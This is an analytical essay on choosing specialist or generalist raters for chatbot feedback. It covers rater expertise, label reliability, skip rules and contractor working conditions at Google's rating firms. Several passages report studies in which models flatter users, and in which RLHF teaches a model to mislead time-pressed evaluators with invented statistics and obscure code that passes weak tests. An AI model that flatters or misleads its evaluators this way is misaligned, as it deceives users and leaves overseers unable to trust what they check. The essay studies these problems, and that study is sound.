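On the evidence account, the company should ask a pharmacist or a doctor to judge the two answers to the parent's paracetamol question, 180 milligrams and 600. The extension account leads to the same conclusion, because the designers want the model to give the correct dose and few of them know what it is. Authority doesn't help here, because 600 milligrams would be too much even if a perfectly representative panel voted for it.

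But a pharmacist's knowledge doesn't settle everything about the item. Suppose both answers give the correct dose, but one also refuses to go further until the parent has spoken to a professional. Choosing between them means weighing the risk of a mistake against the inconvenience to parents who can't reach anyone at night. The pharmacist can estimate the risk, but the company, or possibly the public, should decide how much risk to accept, since the company will be responsible for the result.

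Suppose one version of the short story is brisk and clear and the other is slower, with stranger sentences. If the company wants its model to have a particular style, extension is enough. It should hire people who can recognise that style, and they need MFAs only if the designers share the taste of MFA programmes. Coyne thinks companies are entitled to make this kind of choice about their own products.

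Which readers the company should consult depends on what it wants to learn. MFA readers are the better choice for judging which version sounds more like Wallace, since their agreement on style was 0.58 under prompting, compared with 0.10 for general readers. To learn which version most users will enjoy, the company should ask a sample of users, because MFA readers' choices would have predicted the wrong winner for quality. But if the user plans to submit the story to a literary magazine, the relevant readers are its editors, whose taste is probably closer to the MFA group's. There is little reason to give anyone authority over the style, because a user who dislikes it can ask for another.

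Coyne's political example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Joe Biden won, and neither the company's preferences nor a panel's vote can change that. Coyne still assigns the decision about whether to answer to authority, arguing that it needs democratic input. This seems to give the panel too much power. If it voted for silence, the model would withhold a well-established fact from everyone, including users who asked in good faith. It would be better to treat the election result as a matter of evidence and ask a representative group about questions that evidence can't settle, such as whether the model should volunteer opinions on abortion.

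Even for political questions, extension has the advantage of making clear who is responsible, though it lets a few designers decide how a very large number of people hear about politics. Replacing generalists with political scientists would make the factual judgments more reliable, but it would not give the company a better claim to decide the rest.

Coyne recommends having suitable raters judge each quality separately instead of collecting one overall preference. For the paracetamol question, a pharmacist could judge the dose and a sample of parents could judge whether the instructions are clear. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how to weigh clarity against accuracy. Coyne accepts that this decision raises the same question again of whether the designers should decide, evidence should settle it, or a representative group should have the final say.

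### The case for generalists

Generalists have a good claim to judge ordinary answers because they resemble the people who will use those answers. An explanation that confuses readers doesn't help them, even if a specialist finds it precise. Specialists may also reward qualities that matter mainly to their profession. The MFA readers in the fiction study were judging work by people from the same kind of programme, and Chakrabarty and colleagues consider their general readers more representative of book buyers. A company that followed only the MFA readers might produce fiction that writers respect but most of its users find boring.

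But hired generalists resemble users only roughly. The general readers in the fiction study all had degrees, were born in the United States or Britain, and were paid to read passages they had not asked for and had no use for. To learn what users want, a company can ask them directly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) examines one such method, in which ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Unlike a hired rater, the user knows what the question meant and what the answer is for. But users aren't paid to read both answers carefully, and many may click on one just to continue. The paper proposes estimating how attentive each user is and filtering the data accordingly.

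A second problem is that people can like an answer that is bad for them. Asking users directly doesn't solve this, and generalists' resemblance to users doesn't help, since they are likely to enjoy the same flattery.

### The case for specialists

Laypeople miss many medical errors, so a company can't use their satisfaction to judge whether a treatment is safe. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with relationship advice, where errors are less clear. In the study, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some used a sycophantic version that tended to affirm whatever they had done, and the others used a version that did not.

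People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9 percent higher for quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. An experiment with 804 people who read about hypothetical conflicts had similar results. A developer who trained a model on these quality ratings would be rewarding the behaviour that made people less willing to make amends. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions immediately afterwards, so it remains unclear how many friendships would have been damaged.

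This is good evidence against relying on users' satisfaction, but weaker evidence for hiring specialists. The hypothetical conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the person asking was in the wrong. Ordinary people therefore set the standard that exposed the flattery. They had no part in the quarrel and were asked who was at fault, not which answer they liked. A company might get much of the benefit of a specialist by asking generalists a more specific question. This probably has limits, since lay raters in *What Users Cannot See* missed many endorsements even when told to look for them.

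OpenAI had to choose between the judgment of users and experts in April 2025, when it was preparing an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated evaluations generally looked good and a small group of users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. The company sided with the users and launched the update. The new model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days and later described the launch as "the wrong call". The update had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

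The testers deserved more attention than they got, but they were not psychologists or counsellors. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who had absorbed its written principles for how the model should behave, so in Coyne's terms they were extending the designers' judgment. They also did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some worried more about changes in tone and style. The episode supports giving experienced reviewers the power to stop a launch, but it doesn't show that subject specialists would have caught the problem.

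### Labels without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels don't reflect any preference, which challenges the assumption so far that both groups have preferences. They draw on decades of survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

A clear example of inconsistent rating comes from PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chatbot answers. A user wrote "Hello", and the model greeted the user and offered to help. One rater scored this same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A better qualified rater would not have helped, because the exchange contains almost nothing to judge.

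Ghafouri and colleagues separate four kinds of response. In a non-attitude, like the scores for "Hello", the rater has no preference. A constructed preference forms on the spot, so it can change with whatever comes to mind. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, for example when an instruction is confusing or the rater misreads the answer. A genuine preference should stay fairly stable when the company repeats or rewords the question.

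Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where the same rater scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They had selected only inconsistent cases, so these proportions can't be extended to all labels. They also had to infer what each rater was thinking from the content and the scores.

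Raters' inconsistency can matter for safety. In PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful requests are, one rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of the requests. On average, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher.

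The new verdicts weren't necessarily better. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent raters may partly just favor lenient ones. The researchers have not tested whether a reward model trained on the filtered labels would work better. They found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained very little of the inconsistency, so a company probably couldn't avoid it by screening applicants for those traits.

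Low agreement among raters can mean that their tastes differ or that they lack settled preferences. In the fiction study, general readers' agreement on quality under prompting was only 0.08, which Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute to diverse tastes. If that is right, readers who saw the same pairs again a month later would mostly repeat their choices, while readers without a settled preference would often switch. A company can test this cheaply by repeating a small share of its items. The test won't detect harmful preferences, because a rater who always rewards flattery is also consistent.

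## What goes wrong when raters judge or write about subjects they do not know?

Raters who can't check the facts in an answer tend to judge the writing instead, so they reward answers that are long, fluent and confident. When they write answers themselves, the model learns to reproduce their mistakes. Hiring more raters helps if they make different mistakes, but it can make things worse if the same misleading answer appeals to most of them.

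### Judging the writing instead of the facts

Suppose a generalist compares two explanations of a blood test. One is short and correct. The other is twice as long and neatly organised, but wrong about what a high result means. The rater can see the length and organisation but not the error. Choosing the longer answer is understandable, because people who write carefully often check their facts carefully too. But that connection is weaker for language models, which write fluently whether or not they have the facts right.

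In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) varied the writing and the facts separately. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions that differed in length, factual errors and quality of English, and they edited the answers by hand where it had not followed instructions. The judges, 377 workers on Mechanical Turk and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, compared the versions in pairs. Wu and Aji converted their choices into Elo ratings. A version rated 100 points above another should get about 64 percent of the wins between them, counting a tie as half a win.

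| Version of the answer | Rating from crowdworkers | Rating from people with master's degrees |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 words, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| About 50 words, correct | 970 | 1029 |
| About 100 words, several major errors | 1025 | 892 |
| About 50 words, several major errors | 937 | 832 |

Crowdworkers rated the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones. Their ratings imply that the wrong answer would get about 58 percent of the wins against the correct one, compared with 31 percent among the people with master's degrees.

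The errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Wu and Aji also chose questions that need no special expertise, so ignorance is probably not the main explanation. Many crowdworkers apparently didn't read closely, although the interface made them wait 20 seconds before they could submit. The comparison group was also small and judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs. The experiment is good evidence that inattentive raters reward length, but weaker evidence about how attentive raters judge an unfamiliar subject.

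Wu and Aji also asked raters about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, much as Coyne recommends. On accuracy, short correct answers scored 963 with crowdworkers and short answers with major errors scored 955. Asking separate questions doesn't help if raters can't or won't check the facts.

The raters in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) were more attentive. The researchers included some answers to a completely different prompt as a check, and raters marked these down more than 97 percent of the time. The researchers also gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of crowdworkers looked for specific faults, such as factual errors, while other groups scored overall quality and assertiveness. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

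Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, perhaps because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Across all answers, assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. That correlation could exist without any bias, since a good answer may justify a confident tone, but this can't explain the missed errors. The main weakness is that the researchers provided the "expert" judgments used to test their own hypothesis, which they acknowledge were not strictly unbiased.

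Raters who think poorly of one quality of an answer also seem to judge its other qualities more harshly. They reported more factual errors in the answers to the wrong prompt, even though their instructions told them to judge facts independently of the request. But style can sometimes indicate accuracy. The researchers found fewer factual errors in answers written in more complex language, so a rater who trusted technical vocabulary would have done slightly better than chance on that material.

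*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a protocol that tells raters with STEM degrees to put correctness first and consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. The raters also see a reference answer. A rater who doesn't know the subject can't follow the instruction to put correctness first without one.

### Training a model on hurried judgments

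Unlike in those experiments, ratings in RLHF change the answers the model gives. If raters consistently overlook a certain kind of mistake, training can steer the model towards answers that contain it.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on reading and programming in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the reading task, a small Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it.

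| Task, and what training rewarded | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: a model of chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading: a model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

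Evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, although the models were barely more accurate. Between 71 and 90 percent of the evaluators made more errors on the trained model's work, so the problem wasn't limited to a few gullible people. The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so evaluators don't seem to have been less careful.

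The trained reading model was better at making a wrong answer look well supported. In one case it defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics on how many billions the policy would add to national economies, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. After training, the programs were harder to read, so the students relied on tests, usually simple ones. One program passed every test its evaluators wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent, but its error was easy to find because the code was clearer. These students knew how to program, so some knowledge of the subject does not protect raters enough when time is short.

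Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later examined the code and concluded that much of the effect may come from faults in the experiment. The experiment cut each training passage to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, the remaining text was not enough to determine the right answer in 86 to 88 percent of cases. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage. Under these conditions, the language model could still learn to sound right but had almost no chance to learn to answer correctly.

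Chandna and colleagues then repeated the first of the three experiments with a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the language model and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed around 50 percent in the original experiment. When they removed the passages, accuracy fell back to near chance. They had no human evaluators and did not rerun the programming task. In that task, training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect.

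Wen and colleagues defended the design in a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with the critique. They said many companies lack the computing power for long inputs. They also said they had withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters have no time to check a long source either.

The critique seems right that the original experiment is poor evidence about RLHF in general, because a company would normally give its model the text it has to answer questions about. But a reward model without the passage is in much the same position as a rater who doesn't know the subject, since both can judge only whether the argument sounds plausible. The experiment is still useful as an extreme case in which the feedback contains almost no information about the facts. It is unclear how much of the damage came from the uninformed feedback, because the corrected version restored the passage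 to the language model and the reward model at the same time.

The results for the human evaluators are also valid despite the critique. People with three minutes accepted about two-thirds of the model's wrong answers, regardless of how it came to write that way.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that satisfaction and misleading language increased together in another RLHF experiment. More than 80 percent of the trained model's responses got the top rating, a 48 percent increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements. The evaluators scored satisfaction, so their ratings did little to discourage any of these.

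### When the rater writes the answer

A rater who writes a demonstration can introduce mistakes the model would never have made, whereas a rater who compares answers can only choose wrongly among those shown.

In supervised fine-tuning, the training procedure makes each word of the demonstration more likely, given the prompt and the words before it. It does so by reducing this quantity, the loss:

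loss = −[log P(word 1 | prompt) + log P(word 2 | prompt, word 1) + …]

Suppose a rater answers the parent's question about paracetamol with a dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram. If the model has already learned that the usual figure is 15, it gives "50" a low probability, so that number adds a lot to the loss. Training then pushes the model hardest at the word it would have got right. One such demonstration is unlikely to outweigh the model's earlier training data on paracetamol, but a mistake that many raters share could have more influence. The loss also does not distinguish what the rater knew from what they guessed.

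Raters can also miss errors when they rewrite answers. A super rater with a master's degree in creative writing might make a clumsy answer about medication clear and reassuring without noticing that the dose is wrong. The rewrite is more dangerous because readers have less reason to doubt it. If the company also uses the two versions as a preference pair, the preferred example will contain the wrong dose.

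Even a correct demonstration can teach a model to make things up. If the demonstration states a fact the model hasn't learned, the model can match it only by making a specific claim that nothing it has learned supports. It might then do the same with other questions. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning a Google language model on short factual questions, some of which it could already answer. The model learned the unfamiliar answers more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it could previously answer. Stopping the training early prevented most of this decline.

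Katie Kang and colleagues found in the same year that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the answers to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those answers admitted ignorance, the model's answers were more likely to do so too. This suggests that a rater who bluffs through an unfamiliar topic instead of writing "I'm not sure" may teach the model to bluff.

But in both studies, "unfamiliar" means unfamiliar to the model. A specialist who writes a correct but obscure fact could encourage the model to make up more than a generalist who repeats common knowledge would. Replacing generalists with specialists would make the demonstrations more accurate but wouldn't remove this risk. It is also uncertain how well results from short factual questions apply to the long answers that companies now commission.

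### How much an unreliable label is worth

Suppose a company wants to compare two models, and model A really does give the better answer to 60 percent of prompts. Raters pick the better answer with probability p, and their mistakes are random. The share of labels in favour of A is then

0.5 + (2p − 1) × (0.6 − 0.5)

If one model gives the better answer in 60 percent of comparisons, perfect raters will prefer it 60 percent of the time. That share falls to 58 percent if raters pick the better answer 90 percent of the time, and to 51 percent if they do so 55 percent of the time. If they are right only half the time, the share is 50 percent whichever model is better, so the labels contain no information about which model is better.

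The less accurate raters reduce A's visible lead from 8 points to 1, while the random variation in the result stays almost the same. That variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead one-eighth as large takes 64 times as many labels. A company that needed 1,000 labels from the more accurate raters would need 64,000 from the others. In general, the value of a label scales with (2p − 1)², where p is the rater's accuracy. This is 0.64 at p = 0.9 and 0.01 at p = 0.55.

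The same calculation applies to the superconductor physicist, who had a 95 percent chance of being right about the white dwarf and 55 percent about the paracetamol dose. Her label on the dose is worth about 1/81 of her label on the white dwarf, but a programme that pays by the hour pays the same for both if they take equally long.

Cheap labels can therefore be poor value. The advertised rates are $90 an hour for maths and science specialists and $15 for entry-level annotators. If both work at the same speed and the specialist is right 90 percent of the time, the generalist is better value only if right more than about 66 percent of the time. At 55 percent, the generalist's labels cost over ten times as much as the specialist's for the same amount of information. On everyday questions, where the two are about equally accurate, the generalist is clearly the better choice.

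### When more raters make it worse

Random mistakes are a matter of cost, because a company can always buy more labels. This stops working once raters are more likely to be wrong than right. If three raters judge an item independently, the chance that the majority is right is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. At p = 0.45 the total is 42.5 percent, which is worse than asking one rater.

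| Number of raters | Majority right if each has a 55% chance | Majority right if each has a 45% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |

Someone who knows nothing and flips a coin is right half the time, so ignorance alone doesn't explain a 45 percent chance of being right. Something must draw raters to the wrong answer. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers were drawn to longer answers, which misled them when the short answer was correct. Wen and colleagues' evaluators, choosing between two answers, were wrong 58.5 percent of the time in one condition.

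A rater's overall accuracy can conceal the problem. Suppose raters are right 80 percent of the time on three-quarters of the items, but only 45 percent of the time on the rest, where the wrong answer is warmer and better organised. Their overall accuracy is 71 percent, which sounds acceptable. But if enough raters vote on each item, the majority will be right about nearly all of the first group and wrong about nearly all of the second, so the labels will look very reliable even though almost a quarter of them are wrong.

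Checking agreement won't reveal mistakes that raters share, because those raters agree with each other. A filter like NVIDIA's, which keeps the three closest labels, could even discard the label from the one rater who noticed the error. A reward model also learns consistent mistakes more readily than random ones, because random errors follow no pattern.

Shared mistakes may also come from working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that sustained stress or distressing material could change what raters prefer, but they have not measured this effect. If it changed many raters' preferences in the same direction, averaging their labels would not remove it. A short deadline is a simpler possible cause, because everyone on the project has only a few minutes and so has the same reason to skip checking.

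### Bard's raters in 2023

The clearest public account of such deadlines comes from the early months of Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported for Bloomberg that raters at two Google contractors, Appen and Accenture, described themselves as scared, stressed and underpaid. According to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*, raters sometimes had as little as three minutes for an answer.

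The raters for Google's Bard chatbot had no specific expertise in the subjects they judged, which ranged from medication doses to state laws, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in OSNews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked*. In its guidelines, Google told raters to use their current knowledge or a quick web search, and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one example from the training documents, raters had to judge Bard's advice on the dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

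With a quick search, a rater could confirm in well under three minutes that adults usually start lisinopril for high blood pressure at 10 milligrams a day. It would be much harder to notice that an answer had left out the lower starting dose for people who take a diuretic or have poor kidney function, because the rater would first have to know that these affect the dose.

In one task, raters saw Bard's answer along with selected sentences and their sources, and Google warned them that the answer might misrepresent the evidence. Checking whether a source supports a sentence requires careful reading but often little medical knowledge. It still takes time, and the raters seem to have had an incentive to rush. TechHQ's *Questionable ethics behind the training of the Google Bard AI?* reports that Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater who had written to Congress about the deadlines, said an automated system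 flagged people who worked too slowly. In the Alphabet Workers Union's *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* (2023), he said he had been rating for Google for ten years and earned $14.50 an hour.

### Deadlines and training in 2025

Two years later, data workers at several companies described similar conditions. In the survey of 160 US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69 percent had to meet an average estimated time for each task. More than half of these said the time was often too short to do the task accurately.

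The estimate can also determine pay. A worker at Telus, another of Google's contractors, described having five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video was three hours long. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, that would cut the worker's real pay to $7.50 an hour. A rater paid this way who looks up an unfamiliar drug does the research for free, so it makes sense to judge the answer by its style instead.

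In the survey, 46 percent of workers also said that, several times a week or more, they received tasks they were not adequately trained for. The report's summary puts the share who "regularly" receive such tasks at 87 percent, but this includes 37 percent who answered "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said that raters had to reach 97 percent accuracy using documents that didn't cover the range of answers they saw each day. Training is separate from subject knowledge, so a doctor may be unsure how to apply a project's scoring scale, and a rater who knows the scale perfectly may know nothing about medicine.

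Some workers had relevant knowledge, but the programme made poor use of it. A rater with a PhD said the company had recruited experts in specific areas of biology, then gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees, apart from one task. A business specialist who had worked for Outlier, Scale AI's platform, said a reviewer without a business background marked down a response the specialist had written. The specialist could appeal, but managers often advised people to improve their average by submitting more work instead. If reviewers reject correct answers they don't understand, writers have a reason to produce what reviewers expect.

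The survey can't show how common these problems are across the industry. The researchers tested the questions on union members, then recruited people through social media and worker networks, so workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond. But the accounts come from several companies and are consistent with the Bard documents. GlobalLogic's later instruction not to skip unfamiliar items, which Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* also reported, also supports these accounts.

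### The effect on released models

It is not known how much feedback of this kind changed Bard, Gemini or any other released model. In 2023, Google said such ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models", according to OnLabor (2023), and it gave the Guardian a similar statement. If Google used the ratings only to measure progress, a mistake shared by many raters would not have trained the model directly, but it could have led Google to release the wrong version. Google has not said how many ratings concerned subjects the raters didn't know, or how it filtered and weighted them.

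People also can't identify the cause of a chatbot's mistake from the mistake alone. A model that confidently gives a wrong dose may have learned it from a rater's demonstration, a web page, or a reward model that favoured confident answers, or it may have made the number up.

A company could measure the effect by having raters who know the subject and raters who don't rate the same items under the same deadline. It would then train a model on each group's labels and ask specialists to check the models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Each public comparison covered so far, including NVIDIA's and Jha's, leaves out part of this test.

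## Should raters be allowed to skip items they do not understand?

Raters should be able to skip items they can't judge, as long as someone better qualified then judges them. Skipping achieves little if those items are dropped. Making raters guess does harm if the company treats the guesses like any other label.

### What changed at GlobalLogic

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic told raters to skip tasks for which they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". It then passed on a new instruction from Google: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters now had to rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the field. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) summarises the change, which TechCrunch reported after seeing the internal guidance.

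Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a rater without a scientific background could previously have skipped. After the change, raters could skip an item only if it was "completely missing information", such as the whole prompt or answer, or if it had harmful content that required a special consent form, and neither ground depends on what the rater knows.

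One rater objected in internal correspondence that skipping had been meant to improve accuracy by "giving it to someone better". The rater assumed that GlobalLogic passed skipped items to people who knew more, but it is unclear whether it did. If the items went back to the same pool, or nobody rated them, the old rule kept out some bad labels but did not produce better ones.

The old rule also relied on raters to recognise their own limits. The superconductor physicist would probably have skipped the paracetamol question but rated the one about p-values because she thought she understood it. People usually notice when they don't understand coding or maths, the two examples in the instruction. But an answer about medication can be so easy to read that a generalist doesn't realise judging it takes expertise.

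### Google's reply

Google spokesperson Shira McNamara told TechCrunch that raters also give valuable feedback on style, format and "other factors". She repeated Google's usual position that ratings help it measure its systems but do not directly affect its algorithms. A spokesperson told Engadget that the new wording need not affect Gemini's accuracy, because Google was asking raters to rate only the parts they understood. A rater without subject knowledge could still report a formatting problem, for example.

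Google is right about style. A novelist can tell that an answer about heart valves repeats itself or ignores half the question, and the old rule discarded those judgments. They are also a large part of rating. Wang and colleagues searched the explanations that raters wrote for their HelpSteer3 preferences and found words associated with clarity and coherence in 49.5 percent and with correctness in 49.4 percent. In the STEM subset, the figure for correctness was 62.4 percent. These figures are rough because a keyword search misses explanations that use other words.

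Ratings used only for measurement can still lead Google to release the wrong version of Gemini. The statement about algorithms addresses only the fear that Gemini will learn a wrong dose from a generalist's guess.

Google also did not explain what happens to the notes. It could exclude ratings with notes when it measures accuracy, or send those items to a specialist, but it hasn't said that it does either. The spokesperson pointed instead to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark Google had released that week. The benchmark checks whether a model's answer is accurate according to the material supplied with the question, so it doesn't cover a parent who asks about a dose without supplying a leaflet.

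It is unclear whether the rule outlasted the layoffs of August 2025.

### Skip rules elsewhere

Several other rating companies allow skipping but limit it. According to Kaya Tasks' page *What is the Skip Task feature?*, each annotator gets five unpaid skips a day. The annotator has to choose a reason, and the situations the page suggests all involve unclear instructions or mismatched labels, not missing knowledge. A skipped task returns to the pool once for someone else to try. If that person also skips it, Kaya Tasks flags and withdraws it.

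According to Neevo's *What happens when I "Skip this task?"*, the limit on skips varies by job, and some jobs have no skip button. Neevo doesn't pay for skipped tasks. If too many people skip the same task, the company removes it and gives them their skips back.

Neither company's rule sends a difficult item to someone who knows more. At Kaya Tasks, a question about heart valves could pass from one generalist to another and then be dropped. Unpaid skips also discourage honesty, because a rater who spends three minutes finding out that they can't judge an answer is paid only if they guess.

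Software makers leave the choice to whoever runs the project. HumanSignal's *Skipping tasks*, part of the manual for its Label Studio program, explains how to forbid skipping altogether or mark individual tasks as unskippable. Annotators and reviewers can't skip those tasks, but managers still can.

Research projects are often more willing to lose items. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a multiple-choice test of how well models understand Urdu, had two annotators check each question and dropped it if either chose the unsure option or if their answers differed. In the guidelines for *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA told raters to skip items that required coding ability and to state their confidence in their other ratings on a three-point scale. HelpSteer3's raters had to flag and skip high-risk requests even when the user presented them as fiction. One example was a request to imagine a dialogue between a psychologist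 and a patient with self-harm tendencies, though a generalist could at least have judged the quality of the writing.

### The case for making raters answer

If raters can skip freely, some will avoid hard work. *Skipped assignments*, a help page from the crowdsourcing platform Toloka, describes people who check medical articles for prescriptions and dosages and are paid the same for each task. They might skip the long articles and label only the short ones, which take 10 to 20 seconds to read. If a long article takes two minutes, someone who labels only short ones earns about eight times as much an hour as someone who labels only long ones.

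Toloka lets clients suspend people who skip several sets of tasks in a row, and its *How to check Tolokers* lists picking out the easy ones as a cheating technique. But it advises against suspending people for skipping when all the tasks are the same size, since they then gain little by it. GlobalLogic paid its raters by the hour, so skipping could have made their day easier but not raised their pay. Google's statements did not mention abuse as a reason for the change.

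Honest skipping can also remove difficult subjects from the data. Suppose a project follows UrduMMLU's rule, and each annotator independently skips 10 percent of everyday vocabulary questions and 40 percent of classical poetry questions. About 81 percent of the vocabulary questions remain, but only 36 percent of the poetry questions, and probably the easier ones. That loss may be acceptable for a test, which is useless if its answer key is wrong, but it matters more in training. If a company drops most of its medical items, the reward model has to score medical answers using patterns it learned elsewhere, perhaps from everyday questions on which the warmest answer was usually good enough.

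Partial knowledge can be useful too. *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* (Li and Varshney, 2017) gives the example of people transcribing speech in a language they don't know. Bengali, for instance, has four consonants that sound roughly like k, kh, g and gh. Transcribers can be asked whether the speaker releases a puff of air, as in kh and gh, and whether the vocal cords vibrate, as in g and gh. An Italian speaker can't hear the puff of air but can hear the vibration, so she can skip the first question and answer the second, which narrows four possibilities to two.

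Google tells raters to rate the parts they understand, which could work in the same way. This approach works for the Italian speaker because the form has a separate place for each answer, so nobody mistakes her judgment about vibration for one about air.

### A hundred medical items

Suppose a generalist rates 100 medical items. She picks the better answer 90 percent of the time on 20 of them, which cover things like sunburn and sore throats, but only 55 percent of the time on the other 80, so her overall accuracy is 62 percent. By the (2p − 1)² measure, her labels are worth much more if the company knows which ones to trust.

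The table gives that value as an equivalent number of perfectly accurate labels. In the last column, the wrong answers to the 80 harder items are more appealing, and her accuracy on them falls to 45 percent.

| What the company does | Value if she is right 55% of the time on the 80 | Value if she is right 45% of the time on the 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all 100 labels equally | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| Lets her skip the 80 and keeps the 20 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
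| Keeps all 100, but counts each unsure label an eighth as much | 13.6 | 10.6 |
| Gives the 80 to someone who is right 90% of the time | 64 | 64 |

Counting all 100 labels equally gives 100 × 0.24², or 5.8. Keeping only the 20 good ones gives 20 × 0.8², or 12.8, so the company more than doubles the value by discarding the other 80. Those 80 contain almost no information, but each adds as much random variation as a good label.

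If she adds a note to each item she is unsure about, the company can keep all the labels and give the doubtful ones less weight. The best weight is an eighth of that given to the other labels, because 2p − 1 is 0.1 for the doubtful labels and 0.8 for the others. This raises the total to 13.6, slightly more than with skipping. GlobalLogic's new rule could therefore produce slightly better data than the old one, but only if somebody uses the notes. If nobody does, the data is worth less than half as much as with skipping.

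Even using the notes can backfire. If the doubtful labels are only 45 percent accurate, they are wrong more often than right, and the company does better by discarding them all.

The largest gain by far comes from giving the 80 items to someone who can judge them. Passing them to a second generalist who is also right 55 percent of the time would add only 0.8. Leaving them unrated biases the comparison, because the 20 remaining items are all about minor complaints. If a new model is better on sore throats but worse on heart valves, those labels will show a convincing improvement.

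The example assumes that the rater knows which items she is unsure about. In Li and Varshney's simulations, a crowd that could skip did much better than a simple majority vote of people who had to answer everything, but asking people to report their confidence in several grades did not help. However, Li and Varshney used the grades only to estimate the crowd's average accuracy, not to give doubtful answers less weight, so their result is weak evidence against a note that separates sore throats from heart valves.

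*Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option* (2016) proposes giving more weight to people who answer more questions, on the assumption that people skip what they don't know. If the crowd's average accuracy is 80 percent, someone who answers all three questions in a set gets a weight of 1.95, and someone who answers one gets 1.25. This fails when people answer regardless of what they know. The paper calls such workers greedy and considers discarding all answers from anyone who never skips. If a company forbids skipping, every rater answers every item, so the company can't use skips to estimate how much each rater knows.

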